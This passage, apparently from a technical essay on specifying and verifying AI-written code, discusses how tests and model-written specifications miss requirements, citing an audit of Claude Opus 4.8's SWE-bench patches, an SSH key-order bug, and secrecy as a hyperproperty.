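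The examples didn't vary the parameter that mattered, so adding more vectors for the smallest parameter set would not have changed the result. The official vectors supplied the right outputs, and nothing suggests that the tests misjudged them.

A larger study by Ma and colleagues measured how much tests miss when checking code rather than specifications. In September 2026, they reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude's patches passed all the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. For each passing patch, a language model then tried to write a new test that the patch would fail and the developers' repair would pass. After this audit, 58.2% of the issues still counted as resolved.

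New tests overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or about 31.5%. Ma and colleagues write that the tests overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the difference between the two rates, so it is a share of all 500 issues.

Some of the overturned patches may be acceptable, since the developers' fix can settle details that the issue doesn't specify. Some patches that weren't overturned may contain errors that the auditor didn't find. The result shows how little a finite test suite may establish, even on a widely used benchmark, but it doesn't give an error rate for specifications.

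### Requirements that no example mentions

Examples cannot reveal a missing requirement if nobody thought to include a case that tests it. Suppose a system should grant every request and never issue a grant that wasn't requested, but the English description includes only the first rule. Every candidate formula may then allow unrequested grants, so comparing the candidates might not reveal the missing rule.

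Philipp reports a case of this kind in an implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The standard computes each session key from four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The proofs succeeded because no specification stated the correct order. The opening exchange between the computers also succeeded because it didn't depend on that order. The error appeared only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If both ends had run the agent's program, both would have made the same swap, and each could have decrypted the other's packets.

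Missing requirements were also the main weakness in the specifications that Ma and colleagues studied. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the issue and the project's code, and asked it to write a specification together with a program that met it. Three language-model auditors then judged each specification. These are the failure rates for the three verification tools in the study:

| Problem with the specification | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
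|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out functions or behaviour that the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Rejects intended behaviour of a function it covers | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Accepts a faulty version of a function it covers | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excludes legal inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The specifications were mostly right about the functions they covered, but they often covered too few. Test cases for the covered functions could all pass while the rest of the repair remained unspecified. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors' verdicts are not proofs, but the gap between the first row and the others is large with every tool.

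Proving code correct against such a specification adds little protection. When Claude wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the issues, compared with 85.0% without a specification. When given the correct specification, it resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements don't concern any single run. Secrecy requires that what an outsider can observe must not depend on a secret. Consider three programs with a secret value of 0 or 1 and a public output:

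| Program | Output when the secret is 0 | Output when the secret is 1 | Keeps the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Always returns 6 | 6 | 6 | yes |
| Returns 5 plus the secret | 5 | 6 | no |

The leak in the third program shows only when the two runs are compared, because no single run is wrong. A run with secret 1 and output 6, for example, could also come from the program that always returns 6.

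For the same reason, no set S of single behaviours can express this requirement. S would have to contain every run of the two safe programs, which together produce all four combinations of secret and output, so it would also contain both runs of the leaky program. Labelling every possible run would not help either, because the intent is not a set of runs. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. A similar difficulty arose in PostcondBench with the method that should sometimes change a message at random, because one unchanged message does not show that the method is wrong.

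The tester can test secrecy by treating a pair of runs as one behaviour. Two runs with the same public input but different secrets and different outputs form a negative example. The specification must also refer to both runs, for instance by describing two copies of the program side by side.

The examples also don't record how long a program takes to run. Philipp notes that this time can reveal a secret even when all the outputs are right, and that no proof about the outputs can detect such a leak. He checked several of the cryptographic routines for timing leaks with two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and made passing these checks a condition for accepting the agent's code. The checks were tests rather than proofs, so the routines could still have leaks that the tools did not trigger.
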